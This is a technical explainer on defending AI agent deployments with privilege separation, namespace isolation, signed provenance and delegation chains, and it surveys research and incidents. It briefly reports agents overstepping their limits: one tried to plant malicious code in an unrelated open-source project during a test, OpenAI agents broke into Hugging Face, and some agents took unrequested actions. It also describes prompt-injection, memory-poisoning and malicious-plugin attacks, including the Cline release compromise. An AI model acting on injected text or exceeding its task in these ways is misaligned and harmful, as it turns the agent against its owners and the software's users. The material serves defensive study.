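# Privilege separation, namespace isolation and cryptographic provenance as controls for AI agent deployments

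## What can be compromised in an agent deployment, and what the four controls do about it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, a program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent finishes its task. Useful agents tend to read text written by strangers, run code, and hold passwords or access tokens. An attacker who gains control of any of these can sometimes use the agent against its owner. An agent can also do damage without an attacker.

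Four kinds of control can limit that damage. Privilege separation splits a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to do serious harm. Namespace isolation uses a Linux kernel feature to give a group of processes its own restricted view of files, other processes and the network. Provenance attestation attaches signed statements of origin to software and data. Verifiable delegation chains provide a record that others can check of how a user's authority passed to an agent and on to further agents or tools. Most of the reasoning behind these controls is older than language models, and some dates from the 1970s.

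### The parts of a deployment, and the path of one tool call

The model only produces text. Its information about the current task comes from its context, the text it reads at each step, which contains the user's request, standing instruction files, source code, error messages, notes from earlier sessions, and any web pages or documents the agent has fetched. An ordinary program, called the host or harness, assembles the context and carries out tool calls. The host runs as a process on a machine such as a laptop or build server, and has that process's access to files and the network. It holds credentials, such as a token for writing to a code repository, loads packages and plugins by outside authors, and may hand work to other agents. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) draws five trust boundaries through a system like this: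 between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tool, local machine and cloud, and agent and the wider software ecosystem.

A company might run a coding agent on its own open-source project. The agent reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file. It edits the repository, installs the packages it needs, hands the tests to a sub-agent, and can trigger a release to the project's users. Jha and colleagues use a scale that runs from autocomplete at level 0 to self-directed agents at level 5. This agent is at about level 4, because a human looks at the finished result but nobody approves the individual steps. A flaw can therefore reach shared systems before anyone has checked for it.

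Suppose a maintainer asks this agent to fix a crash, and the model decides to run the tests. It emits structured text that names a tool (a shell, say) and an argument (the test command). Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The host parses the text, perhaps compares it with a list of permitted commands or asks a human, and starts a process. The operating system decides what the command may do based on the account the process runs under. If the command contacts a remote service, the request includes a credential, which the service checks. The host adds the output to the context as text, and the model reads it before choosing its next call.

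The user's intent gets lost along this path. It starts as one passage among many in the context, but the operating system or remote service receives only a command and a credential. The path is also a loop, so the output of one call, which a stranger may have written, helps determine the next call.

### How a part becomes compromised

A component is compromised once an attacker, or an agent acting outside its task, determines its behaviour. The attack on agents that gets the most attention is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads gets it to follow the text's author instead of the user. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace this to computers keeping code and data in the same memory, which has long let attackers pass off data as code. A language model further blurs the distinction between code and data because any text in its context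 can steer its plans.

An agent forbidden to follow any instructions it comes across would not work properly. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation is outside text that is supposed to change what the agent does. An agent summarising one bug report may find that it depends on another and legitimately read that too. Whether a change of plan is legitimate depends on how far the change goes and where the instruction came from, and current agents have poor information about where instructions come from.

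Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the nearest real case to the coding agent above. In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up an automated workflow in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could file a report and use it to try to get commands run on the build machine. The workflow's permissions only let it read the repository and write to the issue tracker, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials. A researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and went public on February 9 after the company had failed to act. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. Eight days later, someone used the token that still worked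 to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. That version stayed up for about eight hours and also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines.

That incident combined several routes of compromise. The attacker got in through injected text, used a badly placed cache to reach further, and did the damage with a stolen credential. A publishing token works for whoever holds it, so the registry could not distinguish the thief from the company.

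An attacker can also get in through a malicious package or tool. Packages can run code when the agent installs them, and a tool's output goes straight into the model's context, so a malicious tool can attack both the machine and the model, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 1,184 malicious "skills", or add-on instructions and scripts, on OpenClaw's official marketplace. In the paper's own tests, malicious plugins succeeded every time on every set-up that lacked extra hardening, whichever model was used. This type of plugin runs inside the agent's own process, so the model's judgement does little to stop it.

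When agents do exercise judgement, they do so inconsistently. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects whose setup instructions pointed to malicious packages. The agents were far better at noticing a suspicious package name than an untrustworthy source. The harness mattered as much as the model. Agents running the same model caught one attack in 10 of 10 runs with one harness, but in 9 of 30 with another.

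Ordinary software flaws can also compromise a deployment, even when the model does nothing wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) confirmed four that vendors have since patched. One, in software that many sandboxes rely on, let a crafted container reach the host's files. Another allowed command injection in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. The other two affected Claude Code after a user opened an unfamiliar repository but before they decided whether to trust it. One of these let a malicious repository extract the user's API keys.

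Finally, an agent can pursue its own task by means that nobody intended. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent, running with its provider's safety classifiers switched off, tried and failed to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a larger case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Smaller cases are probably much more common. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts, and found no paper on access control that dealt with the problem.

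### The harm possible with no controls

The blast radius of a component is the set of resources it could harm if it were compromised. For the coding agent with no controls at all, running under a developer's ordinary account, it is large. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use, and the agent could commit any of them:

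- It could read source code, API keys and whatever customer data is on the machine, and send them out.
- It could change the repository, or write to its own memory and instruction files so that the compromise outlasts the session.
- It could pass harmful instructions to the sub-agent that runs the tests.
- It could delete the repository or lock people out of it.
- It could publish a release with malicious code in it.

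The last is the worst, since it carries the damage to everyone who installs the software.

Nothing in that list depends on which route the attacker took. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection that achieves little against a tightly confined agent can leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Better models and hardened platforms make attacks less likely to succeed, but the benefit is uneven. Niu and colleagues ran 406 adversarial tasks on three agent platforms with five models, all since superseded, and overall attack success ranged from 20% to 70%. Moving GPT-5.4 to a hardened platform cut the attack success rate from 70% to 22%, partly because the hardened version had dropped some of the features under attack. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every platform, so hardening made almost no difference. A success rate of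 one in five is still high for an agent that strangers can write to all day, so it makes sense to assume that some attacks will succeed and to ask what the attacker could then reach.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and the trusted computing base

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder list it among eight design principles and say its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. Another of the eight, "separation of privilege", is easily confused with privilege separation but means requiring two keys to open one lock. They also advise designers to start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something, which people notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. Agent developers have often relied on lists of prohibitions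 instead. Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub projects, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until the user makes a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 of a project. The right policy lets the agent open that page and write in that comment box, and denies it everything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a new policy. Wiping the context before deriving that policy is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Keeping the context means deriving the policy while the context contains untrusted text.

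Even tightly limited permissions can be misused, as *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows with a story from a commercial timesharing company. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The compiler was a confused deputy, a component tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and its user's, with no way to indicate which one it meant to use.

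Restricting the compiler's write permission to the statistics file would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not make the compiler overwrite it.

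The coding agent is in the compiler's position when text in a bug report leads it to trigger a release, which the agent has the right to do but the report's author does not. The confusion can also start on the user's machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the August 2025 compromise of the Nx software package, in which the malware looked for AI command-line tools on victims' computers and tried to get them to help find sensitive files. Nobody had tampered with the models, and the agents were already installed with access to the user's files.

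The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The US standards agency NIST defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Designers try to keep it small. Saltzer and Schroeder's first principle calls for small, simple protection mechanisms because normal use doesn't reveal their flaws, so people have to look for them by methods such as line-by-line inspection. If only the model's refusal stops a malicious bug report from compromising a release, the model is part of the TCB, and no one can inspect a large language model line by line.

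A model's refusals are also probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If an attacker files 100 malicious bug reports and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from failures should do better. The four controls are therefore meant to move the decision from the model to something more predictable: the host program, the kernel, a signature check, or the service that receives the request. Security then depends on those parts, which sometimes fail too, as the flaws Rashidi lists show.

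### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

Provenance attestation and delegation chains both rely on a small amount of cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has the correct hash from a source they trust can therefore download the file from anywhere and check that it hasn't been altered. After its incident, Cline compared the main program in the unauthorised release with the one in the previous legitimate release. The two had the same SHA-256 hash, which showed that the intruder had not altered the program.

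A hash offers no protection unless someone checks the code against it. In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces for these agents "pin" each plugin to the hash of a reviewed version, so that its author cannot substitute different code later. The agents requested the pinned version but never verified that the code they received matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so the owner of a plugin's repository could replace reviewed code with malicious code without the user clicking on anything.

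A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but not who vouches for it. A digital signature can show who does, and making one requires a key pair. A program generates the pair as two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares with everyone. To sign a file, the owner's software typically computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the file. As far as anyone knows, today's computers can't feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

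A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show that the file is safe, that the signer read it, or that the key's owner is still the only one who has it. The holder of a token like the one Cline lost must send it to use it, so anyone who sees it in transit can use it too. A private key is safer in this respect because it can produce any number of signatures without leaving its owner's machine.

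An attestation is a signed statement that others can check about an artifact, a build or a running machine. Since the incident, Cline has published its npm releases without long-lived tokens, and each version carries an attestation that ties it to a specific source commit and build workflow run.

### Four controls, four questions

Each control answers a different question about the coding agent.

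| Control | Question | In the coding-agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege separation | Who may act on untrusted input? | The part that reads bug reports cannot install packages or trigger a release |
| Namespace isolation | What can a process see? | The test run has the project's files, but not the developer's home directory or keys |
| Provenance attestation | Where did a thing come from? | The host installs a package only if a signed record of its source and build checks out |
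| Verifiable delegation chain | On whose authority does a request come? | The release service looks for a signed grant that leads from a maintainer to the agent and covers this release |

Researchers have mostly studied these mechanisms separately. Rashidi sorted 39 papers into 17 categories and found almost no tests of isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark. But a good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered. Suppose a malicious bug report leads the coding agent to weaken a security check and ship the result, and the company has put only one of the controls in place.

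With provenance attestation alone, the official workflow builds the release from the official repository and signs a true statement of where it came from. Users can verify that the software came from the project, but this does not detect the weakened check. Verifying the model's origin would not help either, since a genuine model can follow a malicious bug report. The agents in the Nx case were also genuine.

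A delegation chain would correctly show the release service that a maintainer authorised the agent to make releases. It records who granted the authority but not the stranger whose text led the agent to use it, so a request from this confused deputy would still appear properly authorised.

Namespace isolation could block the agent's access to the developer's home directory and every other project on the machine. But the agent still needs the repository and the release service to do its job, and the attack uses only those. Cline's workflow ran in a temporary environment with no permission to push code, and Cline found that its source repository had not been changed. The attack reached the release workflow through a cache that the two shared.

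Privilege separation comes closest to stopping this attack, because it targets the step where a stranger's text leads to a powerful action. In the Dual LLM pattern, for instance, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. But privilege separation doesn't prevent a malicious install script from running when the agent has a good reason to install the package. The component that installs packages has never seen a malicious bug report and is doing what the maintainer asked, so the script runs with all of that component's access.

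## Privilege separation: keeping the reader of untrusted text away from powerful tools

Privilege separation began as a way to protect servers from bugs in their own code. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes it as splitting an application into a part that runs with special privilege and parts that run without it. A few mail and file-transfer servers already worked somewhat like this. The paper generalized the idea and applied it to OpenSSH, free software for logging in to a machine over a network.

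### How OpenSSH splits its server

An SSH server has to process data from anyone who connects, before authenticating them. It also needs the privileges of the superuser, the Unix account that can do anything on the machine, to check passwords, use the server's private key and start sessions for other users. When one process did all of this, an exploitable bug anywhere in it, even in the code that decompresses network data, could give an unauthenticated attacker control of the machine.

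Provos and colleagues divided that process into a monitor, which keeps the superuser's powers, and a worker, which handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, the worker runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only one part of the file system, an empty directory it can't write to. When the worker needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request over a local socket, and the monitor checks the request before acting on it.

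The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and which ones are valid depends on the stage of the login. At first the worker can request key-exchange parameters and one signature. It can then submit a user name, and only after that a password. If the monitor receives an invalid request, it shuts down. Its replies reveal as little as possible. For example, the worker needs a signature made with the private key to prove the server's identity. The monitor signs the data itself and returns only the signature, so someone who hijacks the worker never gets the key. After the user logs in, the monitor starts a new worker with that user's ordinary permissions.

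After the split, about 68% of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privilege. If bugs are spread evenly, roughly two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra powers, though the paper acknowledges that this is a rough estimate. Actual bugs are better evidence. Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that could have given an attacker superuser powers, and the split contained all of them. One was in a third-party compression library, so auditing OpenSSH's own code would not have found it, and some were discovered only after the split was in place. The split required changing only about 2% of the existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it caused no noticeable delay at login. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

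A hijacked worker can still use up the machine's resources or open connections to other services on the local network. It can also send the monitor malformed requests that may trigger a bug, so the monitor's request-handling code needs the most careful audit.

### What sets it apart from least privilege and sandboxing

An SSH server needs superuser powers to do its job. If it runs as one process, anyone who hijacks it gains those powers, even if the server follows the rule of least privilege. Privilege separation divides the work so that the part exposed to strangers needs very little power.

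A sandbox restricts a program from outside, usually without access to the program's internal state. Provos and colleagues note that a sandbox around a one-process SSH server can't detect whether a user has logged in, so it has to permit everything a logged-in user might need. The monitor has that information because it checked the password. Sandboxing and privilege separation work well together, and the paper suggests using an outside policy tool to stop the worker from opening network connections.

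Agents have the same problem, because a sandbox around the coding agent can't distinguish between a command to trigger a release that follows from a maintainer's request and one that follows from a stranger's bug report.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a similar split for language models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any time. The controller, which is ordinary software, calls both models, runs the tools, and keeps untrusted text in named variables.

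Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The controller runs the command and reports to the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the text of the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model, which has received only the variable names and none of the email's text, writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

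Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

In OpenSSH, the exposed worker does most of the work and the monitor checks its requests, whereas in the Dual LLM pattern the privileged side issues instructions and the exposed model only responds to them. The OpenSSH monitor is also about 900 lines of code that people can read, although it relies on several thousand more in libraries. Nobody can audit the privileged model that way, so the pattern's security depends mainly on the controller never passing untrusted text to it. Willison worried that one mistake while adding a feature could undo all the protection, and he called the whole solution "pretty bad" because of its complexity and the burden it places on users.

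### Splitting the coding agent

In this example, the reader is the quarantined model and the actor is the privileged one. A maintainer asks the coding agent to fix a crash described in a bug report. The controller fetches the report and stores it as a variable. The actor calls the reader to identify which module the report concerns, and the controller checks the answer against the project's list of modules. The actor then opens that module, runs the tests and writes a fix. If the report contains an instruction to trigger a release, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't trigger anything. Through this channel, a malicious report can at most send the actor to the wrong module.

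Besides the name of a module, a good bug report may give the steps that cause the crash, an error trace and perhaps a suggested fix, but the actor sees only the name. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a class of tasks that the pattern can't handle at all, in which the untrusted data itself specifies the actions to take. "Follow the steps in this report" is such a task.

A software engineering agent also reads code and documentation written by outsiders. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe several designs for such an agent. In the safest one, a quarantined model converts the outside material into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The agent then loses the plain-language explanations and examples that programmers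 routinely use. Even for this design, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say only that an injection is unlikely to survive the formatting.

Another option is to use a single agent that starts with all its tools and loses the dangerous ones when it first reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this works under certain conditions. The agent must follow a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted, and each injected instruction must amount to a single tool call. The proof also assumes that an attacker can see the agent's messages but can't measure their timing. Under these conditions, if the host permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, the agent leaks no more than it would with a model that ignores injections. The host can't wait to revoke the tools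 until just before the agent reads a secret, because the agent may already have private data in memory.

Dongol applies this to a reported attack that closely resembles the coding-agent case. An issue on a public GitHub repository contained instructions for an agent to gather private information and publish it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Revoking the agent's ability to open pull requests as soon as it reads an issue stops the attack, but it also prevents the agent from submitting a real fix, so someone else has to do that. This limitation is not a failure under the proof's definition of security, which even an agent that can do nothing satisfies perfectly.

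### The safety argument

The case for the reader and the actor rests on four premises:

1. Only the reader sees untrusted text.
2. The reader has no tools that can do harm.
3. The platform enforces both tool lists, whatever the models output.
4. Nothing that the reader passes on can instruct the actor.

If all four are true, untrusted text can't cause the agent to make a harmful tool call that the user's request did not lead to. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require either model to recognise an attack, but any of the four may be false in a given deployment.

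### Keeping untrusted text away from the actor

The coding agent split described above breaks the first premise, because the actor runs the tests and reads their output, which includes error messages written by developers of outside packages. To fix this, the controller would have to treat test output as untrusted too, but then the actor would have to debug without seeing any errors.

Untrusted text can also get in by routes that are easier to overlook. In Willison's pattern, whatever the user types is trusted, but users paste in text from elsewhere. Tool descriptions come from whoever made the tool, and the host often loads them into the context at the start of a session. Dongol notes that even the user's own calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

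An agent's memory can carry an injection from one session to the next. In the SpAIware attack, a web page or document caused ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded that memory, and the instruction made ChatGPT leak the user's messages. In Dongol's model, treating the memory as untrusted text prevents this, but starting each session with an empty context does not if the host then loads the memory as trusted.

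Systems with several agents need the same precautions whenever one agent passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the example of an injection hidden in a database, which passes from the agent that queries the database to the agent coordinating the work. Separating privileges within one of these agents does not protect the other, so the coordinator also has to treat what it receives as untrusted.

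### Which tools are harmless

A component with read-only permissions can still be unsafe. Cline's bug-sorting workflow had very limited permissions, but an attacker could exploit its shell and shared cache.

An agent can leak information just by reading web pages, even if it sends no messages and changes nothing. In one of Dongol's examples, an injection makes the agent open one of two web pages depending on the value of a secret. The attacker runs the server for both pages and learns the secret by seeing which one the agent requests. A reader that can fetch web pages is therefore harmless only if it has no access to sensitive information.

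A reader with no tools can still do harm through text that the controller shows to the user. Willison points out that displaying an image is enough to leak private data if the image's web address contains that data. A hijacked reader can also write text that persuades the user to hand over the data. The controller can block images and links to unapproved sites, but it can't do much to stop the text from persuading the user.

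### Enforcement, and the audit of local agents

In OpenSSH, the operating system's kernel denies the worker the monitor's privileges, so the worker remains an unprivileged process even if an attacker can run any code in it. Many agents have no comparable protection. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that people install on their own machines, such as OpenClaw and Nanobot. In these agents, the parts of the host program that build the prompt, parse the model's output, load plugins, write to memory and check permissions all run with the full privileges of the user who started the agent. The paper concludes that such a runtime has "no internal privilege boundary".

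If the reader and the actor are two model sessions inside a runtime like that, their separation depends on the code that enforces their tool lists. A bug in the parser or the permission check can give the reader's output the full powers of the user's account, even if the reader has no tools.

Such bugs are common, at least in OpenClaw. Its maintainers published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. Zhang, Li and colleagues could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of them. Of these, 146 were of high or critical severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which the software lets someone do something they don't have permission to do. Another flaw broke the first premise. The runtime copied the name of a working directory into the model's standing instructions without sanitising it, so whoever chose the name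 could insert text into those instructions.

The advisories are mainly evidence of the kinds of mistake that happen in this sort of code, and the kind that matters most here is a permission check that fails to stop the wrong caller. The numbers don't show what share of deployed agents lack an internal boundary, because the audit tested only OpenClaw and described the others from their general design. They also don't show how many flaws remain. When the paper's scanner was run on the current OpenClaw code, only 6 of the 50 findings that a reviewer checked were real matches.

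A reader agent's isolation also depends on default settings. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of the project's documentation, recommends having a separate reader agent with its tools disabled to summarise untrusted text for the main agent. But sandboxing is off by default, and giving each incoming email its own session separates the conversations but does not change the agent's tool permissions. Every agent can also message every other agent unless the owner restricts this, so someone who sets up a reader and leaves the other defaults unchanged may have let it message the agent with the tools directly.

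### What the reader passes on

Willison's variables are the strictest way to satisfy the last premise, since the actor never sees their contents. *Twin Agent* (2026) treats this as the defining feature of strict privilege separation. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a remaining vulnerability, which Willison acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The reader has to find the address, but an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The actor then sends the document to the address in the variable, as planned.

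All four premises hold in this example. No instruction reached the actor, and it made the tool call the user wanted, but with the wrong value. Dongol's analysis likewise finds that the plain Dual LLM pattern stops injected tool calls but not corrupted values. In Dongol's counterexample, the reader has access to the user's private notes while drafting a reply to a stranger's email, and an injection makes it quote the notes. For the coding agent, a corrupted value might be the name of a package to install, which can do as much damage as an injected command. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind researchers' own system, deals with this by tracking where each value came from.

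Many developers will find opaque variables too restrictive and will let the actor read a summary written by the reader, as OpenClaw's documentation suggests. The last premise is then no longer guaranteed, and experiments are needed to determine whether an instruction in the untrusted text can pass into the summary and influence the actor.

### The OpenClaw experiment

Cheng and Tsao (2026) ran that experiment in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They took attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which contestants wrote emails to trick an email assistant into sending an unauthorised message. Filtering the 461,640 submissions for attacks that had worked and removing duplicates left 22,899. Cheng and Tsao tried all of these on a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. With no added defence, the agent resisted 97.2%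 of the attacks, and the other 649 succeeded.

They then ran those 649 against three defences. In the first, a single agent kept all its tools but had to write its summary of the emails as JSON, a structured format, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The second used two agents. A reader saw the emails and had one tool, which stored a summary, while an actor could send email but saw only what the reader had stored. The third combined the first two.

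| Successful attacks, by task | Single agent | Structured output only | Split only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer from 10 emails plus retrieved documents | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with the attacker after budget figures | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| All 649 attacks | 100% | 14.18% | 0.31% | 0% |

The split did far better than structured output, especially against the attempts to steal budget figures. Cheng and Tsao attribute this to the tool lists, since the reader can't send email however persuasive the injection. That can't be the whole explanation, because the actor can send email and it reads text that the reader derived from the attacker's message. If the reader had copied each email word for word, the actor would have been in much the same position as the original single agent. The split must have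 worked largely because these attacks became much less effective when the reader summarised them.

With both defences in place, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, but the actor did not act on it. A simple filter looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock injection phrases. It recorded matches without blocking them, so it can't explain why no attacks succeeded. This result is also not clearly better than the two successes for the split alone. With no successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 0.5%.

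The 100% in the first column also slightly overstates the contrast. Cheng and Tsao chose these attacks because each had succeeded once against the single agent. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so some would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence. I expect that correcting for this would shrink all the improvements somewhat without changing their order. The paper also gives no utility figures, so it doesn't show how well the split agent handled legitimate email.

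The biggest limitation is that nobody adapted the attacks to the defence. The contestants wrote their emails for a different assistant, so they had no reason, as real attackers would, to write something that would survive being summarised and then influence a second model. Dongol cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the OpenClaw project warns its users of published success rates above 80% once attackers adapt. Adaptive attacks can't give the reader a tool it doesn't have, but they would target the summary, which the actor has to read to do its job and which in this design is free text inside a structured wrapper.

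## How much information may cross between the reader and the actor

An actor that knows nothing about a bug report can't fix the bug. *Twin Agent* measured this on 232 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. An ordinary agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs but also followed 97.0% of the injections that the researchers had added to the issues. When they split the agent into a reader and an actor and let no information pass from the reader to the actor, both rates fell to zero.

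Some other tasks can still be done under a strict split. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the user's top three emails to a colleague is data independent, since the agent can pass the emails in a variable without reading them. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request is data dependent, because the right tool calls depend on what the emails contain.

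AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in which simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tools can return text containing injections. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of the tasks as data dependent, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack. Bug fixing is an extreme case because almost every step depends on the bug report. To make such tasks possible, designers have restricted the type or length of the information that crosses between the reader and the actor, or kept it in labelled variables and checked how the agent uses them.

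### Numbers and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader send to the actor numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list written by the developer. A number can't express a command, and the developer has vetted every item on the list, so an injection can't reach the actor as an instruction. A long enough list of numbers could encode text, so the design also caps the length of lists. Free text can still be passed in an opaque variable, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

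The May 2026 version of the paper tests this on three agents:

| Agent and model | What the actor learns from the untrusted text | Utility without and with the defence | Attack success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Number of reviews and their median scores | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | Time slots that the other person suggests | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
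| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Type of bug, size of fix, suspicious places in the code | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The shopping agent looks for products in a simulated online store. Its reader gives each customer review one score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. The calendar agent arranges meetings by email, and its reader converts the other person's messages into slots on a fixed weekly grid. Neither agent lost any utility, because everything it needed from the reviews or messages could be expressed as a number or a slot.

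Bug fixing needed a more complex setup. The reader explores a copy of the repository, then sends a bug category from a list of about 50, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and a list of code regions. For each region it gives a file number, the first and last lines, and a role, such as a test that probably covers the bug. A separate planner, which never sees the bug report, uses these to write three possible plans in plain English. A judge that has read the report picks the best plan but returns only its number. That choice conveys at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so the actor gets a detailed plan while the report has hardly any influence on its wording.

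Even so, the defended agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the actor not seeing the explanations in real bug reports. They found a format that worked this well only after considerable trial and error on a separate set of tasks, and a developer with a different kind of task would have to repeat this.

The zero in the last column follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code implements it. The zero applies only to injections in the bug report, not to any in the test output that the actor reads.

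### Short hints

*Twin Agent* limits the length of what crosses instead of its type. At each step, the reader may send the actor a hint in ordinary English, of up to 100 characters in bug-fixing tasks. The reader can't run anything, but it sees the bug report and everything the actor has done so far, so the hint can leave out what the actor has already found and include only what it needs for its next decision.

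With these hints, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent, and none of the standard attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility rose from 61.9% to 62.9% and attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. Utility on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks made up for this. In a smaller test on 60 finance and customer-management tasks, attack success was higher, at 3.3% for both models tested. For bug fixing, the two-agent system cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

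Hints probably work better than typed values for bug fixing because they can describe what is wrong as well as where. They can also carry far more information. In a repository with 4,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, one of Jacob and colleagues' code regions conveys about 35 bits: 12 for the file, 10 for each of the two line numbers and 3 for the role. A hint of 100 printable characters can convey more than 650 bits, and the reader can send another at the next step. The actor also reads a hint as language, so an injection in it could work.

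The defence therefore rests on the assumption that short injections seldom work on the strongest models. *Twin Agent* bases this assumption on experience and offers no formal guarantee. As extra protection, another model screens each hint for injections, and the actor's prompt warns it not to treat hints as commands.

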